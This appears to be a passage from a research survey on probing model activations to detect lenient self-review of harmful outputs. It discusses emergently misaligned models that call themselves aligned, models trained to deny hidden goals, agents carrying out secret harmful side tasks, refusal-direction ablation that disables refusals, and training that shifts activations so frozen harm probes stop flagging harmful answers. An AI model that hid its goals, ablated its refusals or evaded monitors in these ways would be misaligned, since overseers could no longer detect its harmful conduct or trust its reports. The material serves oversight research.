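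To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to record activations just before the rating, using the same action in the neutral and self-attributed formats. They would also need harmless actions in both formats, because changing a conversation's layout can shift a probe's score even when the action is equally harmful.

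## Probes of self-assessment and self-report

Several studies from 2026 come close to making such recordings. They probe activations while a model describes its own character, answers questions about what it has just done, or checks an answer it has given. These studies help show whether activations contain information that a lenient review leaves out, although none of the tasks involves rating how harmful a particular output is.

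### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they can use it to produce clearly harmful models without training them to describe themselves in any particular way.

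Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether emergently misaligned models' self-assessment changes with their behavior (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then realigned each model by training it on correct answers or secure code.

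The self-assessment score combines four kinds of question. In the first three, the model chooses between two words such as "harmful" and "harmless", gives a number from 0 to 10, or rates how well a statement describes it. In the fourth, the prompt states a rule, for example that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers record which language the model uses. The table shows averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmfulness score uses the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt.

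| Training | Harmfulness of responses | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia answers, then realignment | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then realignment | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before fine-tuning, harmfulness averaged 0.07. Across all 15 model versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessed harmfulness was 0.79. However, self-assessment can improve much more than behavior, as the second row of the table shows. The two smaller trivia models still had harmfulness scores of 0.52 and 0.60 after realignment, so a developer who relied on their self-assessment would have overestimated how well realignment worked.

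*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* found a larger mismatch in six fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. Each version answered 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. It also read pairs of descriptions, one of a clearly aligned AI system and one of a clearly misaligned system, and chose the system more like itself.

| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful response in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
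|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The researchers call the first three models coherent-persona models because their self-description matches their behavior. They call the other three inverted-persona models. The same split appeared less sharply in Llama 3.1 70B, which chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time after the first three kinds of training and 1% to 14% of the time after the other three.

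The two studies conflict less than this table suggests. On the four kinds of self-assessment question, the inverted-persona models scored 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen model. The insecure-code versions of GPT-4.1 averaged a similar 0.36 for harmfulness. In both studies, training on insecure code moved self-assessment partway towards "misaligned", a shift that a forced choice between two descriptions can hide.

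The researchers also showed each Qwen model its own response next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The risky-finance model picked its own response 99% of the time when that response was very harmful, while the insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time. The alternative had roughly the opposite level of harm, so the risky-finance model could have been choosing whichever text was harmful and the insecure-code model whichever was safe. The task is therefore better evidence of how the models describe themselves than of whether they recognise their own writing.

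A model's self-description can match its behavior even if the model has no access to its internal states. If fine-tuning teaches it to write as a malicious character would, it may describe itself as malicious for the same reason that it gives malicious advice. Self-description can also change with little change in behavior. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on harmful advice, it rated itself as more misaligned than with the harmful advice alone, but its rate of harmful responses was almost the same.

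### Predicted harm scores for particular answers

Self-assessment of this kind is a general description, but the study also includes a task that is closer to self-review. Each model predicted the score from 1 to 5 that an independent evaluator would give its response for harmfulness. In one version of the task it made the prediction before answering, and in the other it saw its actual response first. The researchers then subtracted the score from a judge model:

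error = predicted score − judge's score

Compared with the judge, all the models overestimated the harmfulness of their harmless responses and underestimated that of their harmful ones. Their predictions improved only modestly when they could see the response.

This pattern could also arise without any leniency. Suppose a model predicted a score of 3 for every response. Its error would be +2 on responses the judge scored 1 and −2 on responses the judge scored 5. Any weak or noisy predictor tends to produce errors like these, an effect called regression to the mean. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

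The models made the same errors when they rated one another's responses, which also suggests a general difficulty with the scale. In this test, each model also rated its own responses, presented as the work of an unspecified AI system. Comparing those ratings with the ones it gave to responses presented as its own would have come close to measuring self-attribution bias, but the paper reports only averages over all the models that wrote the responses.

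The coherent-persona and inverted-persona models made similar errors on this task, so a model that described itself as misaligned was not noticeably stricter about its harmful answers than one that described itself as aligned. A self-assessment probe may therefore be a poor substitute for a leniency probe, even if it detects self-assessment perfectly.

### Probes for behavior and self-assessment

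The study's activation analysis is preliminary. The researchers recorded the residual stream at every eighth layer and averaged it over the tokens of the model's reply. They trained one set of logistic-regression probes to separate harmful from harmless responses to the 350 questions. They trained another set to separate self-assessment replies in which the model described itself as misaligned from those in which it described itself as aligned.

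Both sets of probes worked well on held-out replies from the same task, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.95 for harmful behavior and above 0.9 for self-assessment from layer 8 onward. The behavior probes did best around layers 32 to 48. A behavior probe trained on one of the six models performed better than chance on each of the other five, and the self-assessment probes transferred better still.

A probe trained on harmful behavior did not reliably predict self-assessment, or vice versa. The researchers also computed a difference-of-means direction for each task, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular in all six models, with cosine similarity close to zero. The paper suggests that models encode the two properties independently, which would help explain how a model can produce harm while describing itself as aligned.

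### Other explanations for the separate directions

The nearly perpendicular directions also appeared in the coherent-persona models, whose self-descriptions matched their behavior. Independent encoding might make a mismatch possible, but it cannot explain why only one group of models had the mismatch.

Differences between the tasks could also produce separate directions. The model wrote prose about subjects such as discrimination or dangerous advice in the behavior task, but replied with one word or number in much of the self-assessment task. When the researchers subtract one mean from another within a task, they remove any constant difference between the formats, but not features that vary with the label in only one task. These features include topics and phrases common in harmful answers in the behavior task, and the words "misaligned" and "aligned" in the self-assessment task.

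A simple model shows how such features can hide a shared signal. Let s be a component that both directions share, and let a and b be the parts specific to each task, all perpendicular to one another:

behavior direction = s + a

self-assessment direction = s + b

If a and b are each five times as long as s, the cosine similarity is 1 / (1 + 25), or about 0.04. The two directions would look almost perpendicular even though both contain s. Unrelated directions also usually have a cosine near zero. Qwen 2.5 32B's activations have 5,120 coordinates, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.014.

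The high accuracy of the self-assessment probes may have a similarly simple explanation. The probes read activations from the reply, and the label depends on what the reply states, so if the reply is the single word "harmful", a probe only needs to detect that word. Repeated questions may also have made the test easier. The original version of the task ran each wording of a two-word question 25 times, and the paper on the Qwen models does not mention preventing repeats of a question from appearing in both the training and test data.

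A better test would use the same response format in both tasks. A model could answer a harmful question and then describe its own character in prose of similar length, or give one-word replies in both tasks. Researchers could also test a probe for a property that the model probably represents in the same way everywhere, such as positive or negative tone. If that probe also failed to transfer between the two original tasks, the harm probe's failure would be weak evidence of independent encoding.

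The behavioral evidence for a separation is stronger, because the inverted-persona models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. The activation results are consistent with that separation but do not show how the models represent it.

### Reading activations during a yes-or-no question

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies replies to questions about a model's own conduct. Its probes detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that a model makes while believing they are false. The training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations. In about three quarters of them, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant gives a true or false reply.

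The training labels are based on evidence in the conversations or on well-known facts, so the researchers can reuse the conversations across models. Nearly all of these conversations are off-policy for the probed models. The researchers then test whether the probes also detect falsehoods that depend on what a particular model believes.

To score a response, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and insert a reply instead of letting the model write one. They run the probe once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtract:

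contrast score = falsehood score with "Yes." − falsehood score with "No."

The contrast should be high for an untruthful response, where "Yes." is false and "No." is true, and low for a truthful one. Subtracting the "No." score from the "Yes." score helps because the rest of the conversation can raise or lower both. Suppose the scores for "Yes." and "No." are 0.6 and 0.9 after a truthful response, and 0.5 and 0.2 after an untruthful one. The "Yes." score alone would wrongly rank the truthful response as more suspicious. The contrast scores are −0.3 and 0.3, so the untruthful response correctly ranks higher.

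The comparison method uses no probe. It takes the probabilities that the model gives to the two replies:

self-report score = log P("No") − log P("Yes")

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 and "No" a probability of 0.02 scores −3.9. At 0.80 and 0.20, it scores −1.4. The model would most likely answer "Yes" in both cases, but the second score is higher and therefore more suspicious. This makes the baseline harder to beat than the model's written answer. A probe has to beat this baseline to show that activations contain information beyond the model's output probabilities.

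The researchers tested four kinds of probe. The linear probe uses activations from one token, with a separate logistic regression at each of six layers, and averages the results. The second kind replaces each regression with a small neural network. The other two, the axial and covariance probes, combine activations from all six layers and from every token of the follow-up question and reply. The axial probe is a small transformer with about 7 to 8 million parameters, compared with at most about 49,000 for the linear probe. The covariance probe uses the average activation and how activation values vary together across tokens. On held-out FIBS conversations, with activations from the largest Qwen3.5 model, AUROC was 0.925 for the linear probes and 0.998 for the axial probe.

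### Denials of a hidden goal

For the hidden-goal test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. One version, for example, invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety. When it denies inventing citations, the denial is false, but the same denial from a different version is true. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, which stated the goal in the false cases, before applying the probes.

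The researchers trained the probes on FIBS separately for each model. For each model, they compared false denials of its own goal with true denials of the other models' goals. The table shows AUROC.

| Hidden behavior | Linear probes | Axial probe | Self-report score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gives Anthropic researchers overly positive feedback | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
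| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Answers mathematics wrongly in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The linear probes performed about as well as the much larger axial probe. Neither type clearly outperformed the self-report score, which did much better than both on the two models that assume the user's gender. These models' output probabilities therefore revealed much of the information that their written answers denied. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the axial probe detected a median of 40% of the false denials, and the self-report score detected 39%.

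Within each model, the false denials are about one topic and the true ones are about others, so topic could affect the scores. The Bird Labs model provides a check because it pursues its goal only when a line in the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves like the original model for free users. The axial probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free users. Topic, or some remaining trace of the goal, can therefore raise AUROC above chance even when the denials are not clearly false. At a threshold with a 2% false-positive rate, however, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of those to free users.

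The axial probe may have done poorly on the mathematics model because the model did not represent itself as having the goal at that moment. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the model's deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation. A leniency probe could have the same limitation and fail when the model has not recognized that its output is harmful.

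Probe design mattered more in a separate comparison with an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, whose best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on seven of these models. Using similar control questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained 0.94 with the axial probe and 0.74 to 0.86 with linear probes at single layers in the later part of the network. The methods also differed in training data and the token they read, so the probe's design explains only part of the improvement.

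### Beliefs elicited in a neutral context

Two other tests establish a model's belief more directly. In the first, researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model chose the same answer every time. They then added a claim that the answer key listed a particular option. If the model switched to that option, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. Measuring leniency requires a similar comparison, with a rating from a neutral context as the standard for judging a later reply.

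The axial and covariance probes, which read many tokens, did better here than the two single-token designs. With thresholds set on honest FIBS conversations and the models' written reasoning removed, the linear probes detected at most 42% of the false replies on any model. The axial probe detected 53% to 97% on all but the models with the fewest active parameters, with false-positive rates of 0% to 7%. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe's AUROC was close to the maximum, but so was the self-report score's.

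The second test used questions on politically sensitive subjects, on which Chinese models sometimes repeat government positions that a judge model rates as false. The linear probes ranked answers clearly better than the self-report baseline. With the follow-up question and contrast score, they had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. The self-report score ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen3.5 models, including one with fewer than 9 billion. But the truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so differences between topics may have made the task easier. The thresholds also transferred badly to Kimi K3, a very large open model. The linear probes flagged 17% of its false answers, and the axial probe flagged all of them.

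### Comparison with models that monitor themselves

The same method can detect harmful actions by an agent. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to also do something else, such as transferring money to a stranger. After each step they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed the contrast score, with "No." as the potentially false reply. Steps from the start of the secret task onward counted as positive. Earlier steps and every step of the honest runs counted as negative, so a score that detected only the secret instruction would cause false alarms on the earlier steps.

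They compared the probes with self-monitors. A self-monitor is the same model reading a transcript of the agent's actions and giving each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The results for linear probes depended heavily on the agent:

- On Nemotron-3 Ultra in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, the linear probes caught 45.6% of positive steps at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 22.4% for the self-monitor. They also beat the axial probe, which caught 29.9%.
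- On Kimi K3 in the same setting, the linear probes caught only 16.4%, while the axial probe caught 61.2% and the covariance probe 64.5%.
- In BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks, the linear probes' AUROC on Kimi K3 was at most 0.85 with any follow-up question, well below the self-monitor's 0.978.

The covariance probe gave the steadiest results in BashArena. On the same steps and at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 73% of positive steps by the largest Qwen3.5 model, and the self-monitor caught 42%. For Kimi K3, the probe caught 92% and the self-monitor caught 76%. Nemotron's self-monitor had no usable threshold at that rate because it gave the maximum score to slightly more than 1% of negative steps.

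The self-monitors' prompt presents the transcript as the work of an AI agent under supervision, which is closer to the neutral format than to self-review, so their misses are not evidence of self-attribution bias. The self-monitors also had less information than the probes, because their transcript left out the system prompt with the secret instruction, while the activations at each step could depend on it. The self-report score is a fairer comparison because it uses the same conversation and question as the probe. In both settings, the best probe for each agent caught more positive steps than the self-report score at a 1% false-positive rate, though the best probe was not always linear.

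### Predicting whether a model will notice its own error

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) probed a model on a task closer to reviewing a particular output. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. It approved 98% of its correct answers. It also approved 68% of its incorrect ones, which is lenient self-review by an outside standard.

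The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not generated. The researchers measured this with d′, the distance between the signals for right and wrong answers in standard deviations. It was 1.67 for the model's own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong alternatives and 5.08 for unrelated ones. These results do not show that authorship caused the difference, because the model may find its own mistakes unusually convincing whoever presents them.

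The probe, a logistic regression, used the activation at the line break directly after an answer to predict whether the model would approve that answer. The model computes this activation before it reads the instruction to check the answer, so the activation cannot contain the verdict. The best baseline without activations combined the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it had given to the answer's tokens and whether the answer was correct. The probe's AUROC at layer 30 was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the baseline. Among incorrect answers alone, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.958 for the probe in one analysis and 0.892 in another, compared with 0.715 for the baseline.

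The activation therefore predicts the model's verdict well, and the model's stated confidence conveys only part of this information. To test whether the model uses the information, the researchers corrupted the answer's tokens, which almost eliminated the model's ability to detect errors, and then restored the original activation at the line break. At layer 30, this recovered about 74% of the ability. Removing the information at the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

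The probe was much worse at predicting which errors the model could fix. Among 856 incorrect answers that the model changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer was right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the combined behavioral signals did no better than chance.

Even a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would not detect leniency, because it would give the same output when the model approved a wrong answer as when it approved a correct one. Gemma's first answers were correct 75.5% of the time, so the approval rates imply that about 18% of the answers it approved were wrong. The experiment also has no neutral condition, so it cannot separate the effect of authorship from a gap in the model's knowledge. Finally, it tests factual correctness, and a signal for wrong trivia answers may not work for harmful actions.

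### Training a probe on the leniency gap

None of these four studies trained a probe on the difference between neutral and self-attributed ratings. A direct test would start with on-policy outputs, because the bias in ratings of code appeared mainly when the same model had written and reviewed the patch. The outputs should range from harmless to seriously harmful. For each one, the model would give repeated harm ratings in a fresh conversation and in a conversation that presents the output as its own:

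gap = mean neutral rating − mean self-attributed rating

A positive gap means attribution made the review more lenient. If individual ratings have standard deviation σ and the model gives n independent ratings in each format, the standard error of the gap is σ × √(2/n). With σ = 1.5, the standard error is about 2.1 points for one rating in each format, which could hide most biases. Ten ratings in each format reduce it to about 0.7.

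The probe would use the activation at the last token before the rating in the self-attributed conversation, since a monitor would run on this conversation in practice. Linear regression could then predict the gap from that activation.

All the training examples should have the same layout, because a probe trained on a mix of the neutral and self-attributed formats could learn to recognise the layout. Researchers could also insert another model's outputs into the assistant's turn and measure the gaps for those outputs separately. If the probe predicted large gaps when the measured gaps were small, it would probably be responding to the harmful content or the layout.

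Controlling for harmfulness is harder, because harmfulness limits how large the gap can be. On a scale from 0 to 10, an output with a neutral rating of 1 can have a gap of at most 1, while one rated 9 can have a gap of up to 9. An ordinary harm probe would therefore partly predict the gap without detecting anything about attribution. A leniency probe should have to distinguish large gaps from small ones among outputs with similar neutral ratings. For code, researchers should also match patches by whether they pass the tests, so that the probe cannot succeed just by recognising poor work.

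This matching can bring back regression to the mean. Suppose an output's true neutral rating is 7 but a noisy measurement gives 9. If researchers use that measurement both to match the output and to calculate its gap, the gap will be 2 points too large. They should use one set of neutral ratings for matching and a separate set for the label.

The probe would also need to beat simpler methods, including a classifier that reads only the text, a harm probe, and the probabilities the model gives to each possible rating. The last comparison matters because output probabilities were about as informative as the probes in the hidden-goal results. A developer could also ask the model for a neutral rating and measure the gap directly, so a probe would be worth using only if it took much less compute than that extra review.

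The last test is on new tasks and models. Holding out whole tasks, for example by training on code and testing on email, would show whether the probe had learned more than the signs of a bad patch. The transfer results for the six Qwen versions suggest that a probe's weights might carry over to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model. Unrelated models have different activation spaces, so researchers would need to train a new probe for each one and test whether the procedure still works, including on models that judge their own output too harshly.

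## Steering, ablation and training with probe directions

A leniency probe that passed all of these tests would still show only that activations and ratings vary together. Researchers can test whether a model uses what the probe detects by adding the probe's direction to the activations, removing it, or retraining the model to change the probe's score.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes whatever component the activations have along that direction. If v is a direction of length 1:

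steered activation = h + αv

ablated activation = h − (v·h)v

Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so the score v·h is 2. Ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the score from 2 to 5.

If steering works, it shows that moving the activations along v is enough to change the model's behavior, but not that the model relies on v without steering. A large α can move the activations outside their normal range, where even a direction that only partly overlaps with the one the model uses may have a strong effect.

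Ablation tests whether a behavior relies on v. If removing v stops the behavior and the model otherwise works normally, the model needed something in that component to produce the behavior. If the behavior continues, the model may still use the information in v, because the same information may exist elsewhere. When Kumaran and colleagues removed a signal at one token, nothing changed, apparently because another token also carried it. Later layers may also rebuild what ablation removed, which is known as self-repair.

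### The refusal direction

The best-known use of ablation and steering is a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. They found that refusal in a range of open chat models depended largely on a single direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was ablated, and refused harmless ones when it was added.

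The ablation result is strong evidence that the models used the direction to refuse, but it does not identify a direction for producing harm. Ablation removed what had been stopping the models from answering, and later work found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. Ablation also sets v·h to zero for every prompt, so disabling refusal this way disables any probe that reads the refusal direction at the same layer.

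### Accurate probes that read a correlate

A direction can detect a behavior well even when ablating it, or removing it from the model's activations, doesn't reduce that behavior. In 2026, an independent researcher compared detection, steering and ablation for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researcher reported that steering worked in every case and that detection AUROC was at least 0.91, but the detailed results include an AUROC of 0.49 for one direction in Mistral. The table shows whether ablating each direction reduced the behavior.

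| Model and behavior | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, refusals rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | Not at three of four checkpoints |

The proposed explanation is that some directions combine a part the model uses with a part that only correlates with the label. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation drives refusal and the second reflects formal wording. If the harmful training prompts are also formal, they might average (1, 3) while the harmless ones average (0, 0). The difference-of-means direction is then (1, 3), which separates the training prompts well but points mostly towards formality.

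A typical harmful training prompt scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 along this direction. A formal but harmless prompt at (0, 3) scores 9, and an informal harmful prompt at (1, 0) scores only 1. Ablation changes the informal prompt's activation to (0.9, −0.3), so the coordinate that drives refusal loses only a tenth of its value. But ablation appears to work perfectly on the typical training prompt, because it changes that activation to (0, 0). The test therefore needs prompts in which the two coordinates vary separately.

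The researcher proposes a necessity check that developers could run whenever they fit a probe. The developer first removes the direction along which activations vary most within each class, recomputes the difference of means, and takes the cosine between the old and new directions. If the cosine is at least 0.80, the developer keeps the old direction, and otherwise uses the new one. The developer then ablates the chosen direction at every token and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in behavior. The check raises an alarm if the interval includes zero.

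For refusal in Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.54, and the corrected direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points. Across 22 cases, the check found a direction that controlled the behavior in 17 and raised an alarm in the other five. The researcher chose the 0.80 threshold after seeing these cases, so the result does not show how well the check would work on a new model. Self-repair could also cause an alarm.

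A developer who plans to steer or ablate with the probe's direction needs this check much more than one who only uses the probe to flag prompts. The check is also useful after fine-tuning, which can change which features occur together.

### Producing harm and recognising it

Researchers can also remove weights instead of a direction. In April 2026, a group used this approach on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models to test whether harmful answers depend on a mechanism of their own. They estimated how much each weight helps the model write such answers:

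estimated rise in loss if the weight becomes zero = −weight × gradient

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a set of harmful answers, so if removing a weight raises the loss a lot, that weight helps produce them. The researchers calculated this rise from 412 harmful answers and spared the weights that also mattered for 412 ordinary ones. They then pruned the remaining weights with the largest rises by setting them to zero.

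To rule out the possibility that pruning simply made the models refuse more often, the researchers also disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of each answer. They scored harmfulness with StrongReject, which runs from 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one. On requests from the benchmark they had used to choose which weights to prune, pruning reduced the score by 82% in Llama and by 95% and 91% in the two Qwen models, and it lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 points. Removing an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

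The reduction was smaller on a different benchmark. With refusal disabled in the same way, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after pruning, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46. Pruning weights chosen from one category of harm also reduced harmful answers in others, which supports the idea of a shared mechanism. But that mechanism does not cover every kind of harm, since pruning the same weights did not prevent emergent misalignment, which depended on a different set.

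The separation seems to develop during safety training. The researchers compared successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model, with refusal disabled. When pruning was allowed to lower trivia scores by up to 10 points, it reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the model trained on example answers and by 94.1% in the model also trained on preferences between answers.

The group also tested whether a pruned model could still recognise harm. The pruned models often refused even to discuss harmful requests, so the table shows results with the opening words supplied.

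| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Pruning reduced the ability to produce harm much more than the ability to recognise it, so the two abilities depend at least partly on different weights. Recognition still got worse, with the pruned Llama labelling almost a third of harmless requests as harmful. It also refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%.

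Pruning the weights that Qwen2.5-14B used to detect harm gave a less clear result. The model called almost none of the harmful requests harmful but still refused 81% of them. It also answered "no" for every harmless request, so it may have lost the tendency to answer "yes" rather than its ability to recognise harm. In Llama, the researchers could not remove harm detection without damaging the model's general abilities.

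These experiments did not include probes, but they suggest a limit on what a harm probe can predict. If a probe detects the information a model uses to recognise harmful text, its score could stay high even when the model can no longer write such text. The score could also stay the same while further training restores that ability, as fine-tuning on harmful examples partly did here.

### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

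Steering can also test whether a model's preference for its own output has an internal direction. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tries this with news summaries. The model judges the summaries' quality, not their safety, and chooses between two texts instead of rating one.

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 articles, and Llama then judged which summary was better. Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted on the same pairs, and their majority served as the reference. The researchers checked 283 of these decisions by hand. They also ran each comparison in both orders and dropped the pairs in which the order changed the choice. This left three groups of decisions:

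- Undeserved self-preference: Llama picks its own summary, but the reference judges prefer GPT-3.5's.
- Deserved self-preference: Llama and the reference judges both prefer Llama's summary.
- Fair agreement: Llama and the reference judges both prefer GPT-3.5's summary.

The researchers built steering vectors in two ways. The first, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is a difference of means over the last ten tokens:

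v = mean activation for unbiased decisions − mean activation for biased decisions

The second method leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to find a vector that minimises the following loss:

loss = −log P(GPT-3.5's summary) − log(1 − P(Llama's summary))

The training cases were undeserved self-preferences in which Llama assigned its own summary an especially high probability. If a vector reduces that probability from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises the other summary's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.4.

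The researchers compared steering with two other methods, a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the share of decisions each method changed. An ideal method would change all the undeserved preferences and none of the others. "Labels shown" means the prompt told Llama which summary was its own.

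| Method | Undeserved self-preference | Fair agreement | Deserved self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| DPO | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Optimised vector, labels shown | 23% | 83% | 78% |
| CAA vector, labels shown | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimised vector, labels hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| CAA vector, labels hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% |

Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the undeserved preferences, but all four also changed many fair decisions. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation for the CAA results is that both CAA vectors may encode "choose the other summary" more than any bias. A vector that always made Llama choose GPT-3.5's summary would change every self-preference, deserved or not, and leave every fair agreement unchanged, and both CAA vectors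 come close to this pattern.

An intervention can spoil more decisions than it corrects. Suppose 100 decisions include 20 undeserved preferences, 50 deserved ones and 30 fair agreements. Llama matches the reference on the last two groups, or 80 decisions. The CAA vector with labels shown would correct about 19 decisions and spoil about 53, reducing the matches to about 47. DPO would correct about 10 and spoil about 8. DPO may have preserved more fair decisions because its training data included all three groups.

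It is unclear why the warning prompt would reverse every deserved preference and no undeserved one. The figures would make more sense if the last two were the shares of decisions that stayed the same, which would mean the warning had almost no effect.

Whatever the vectors encode, the experiment shows that adding a direction can change a judge's choice, but showing that Llama uses this direction when it favors itself would require ablation. To study self-attribution bias in a similar way, researchers could steer a model while it rates its own harmful actions, then check whether the ratings return to those it gives in a neutral context. They would also need to check that ratings of harmless actions stay the same, because a vector that raised every harm rating would appear to remove the leniency too.

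### Training a model against a harm probe

A developer could also train a model to lower a harm probe's score. This might teach the model to avoid harm, or only to produce activations that the probe scores as harmless. The second outcome would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once it is used as a target.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Mistral 7B and on a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. A probe scored every token of the answers, and training adjusted the model to bring the scores below a margin on the harmless side. A second penalty discouraged changes to the model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

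The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe stays the same, an updated probe is trained further on the model's changing activations, and a retrained probe starts from scratch after each step. They also tested a "polytope", a set of 16 probes applied to a nonlinear transformation of the activations. The table shows StrongReject scores on direct harmful requests, where lower is safer.

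| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Retrained polytope | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because another evaluation of the Llama model trained with the updated linear probe gave 0.35 instead of 0.22. The gap between frozen and changing probes is much larger and appears in both models.

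With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero while the answers stayed harmful. Libon and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless text had moved in the same direction. Suppose harmful text scores 2, harmless text scores −2 and the threshold is 0. If training shifts the activations so that every score falls by 4, harmful text scores −2 and harmless text scores −6. The probe no longer flags anything, although it still ranks harmful text above harmless text and the model may write the same harmful answers as before.

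An updated probe would move its threshold to about −4, so the shift would no longer lower the penalty. To lower it, the model would then have to write different text or make harmful and harmless text harder to tell apart in its activations. In the experiment, the directions of the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° as the activations changed, and the answers became much less harmful.

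*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) reports the same pattern. It also started from models without working refusals, penalised drift from the original model and compared frozen, updated and restarted probes. Because the designs are so similar, the matching results are weaker evidence than a replication with a different method would be.

### Refusals, text quality and later monitoring

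Neither study's models learned to refuse in the usual way. In the experiments by Libon and colleagues, the selected models trained with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. Some responses turned the request into a harmless one, and one gave a dessert recipe. Others looked like compliance but contained only placeholders, or consisted of repeated phrases and empty numbered lists.

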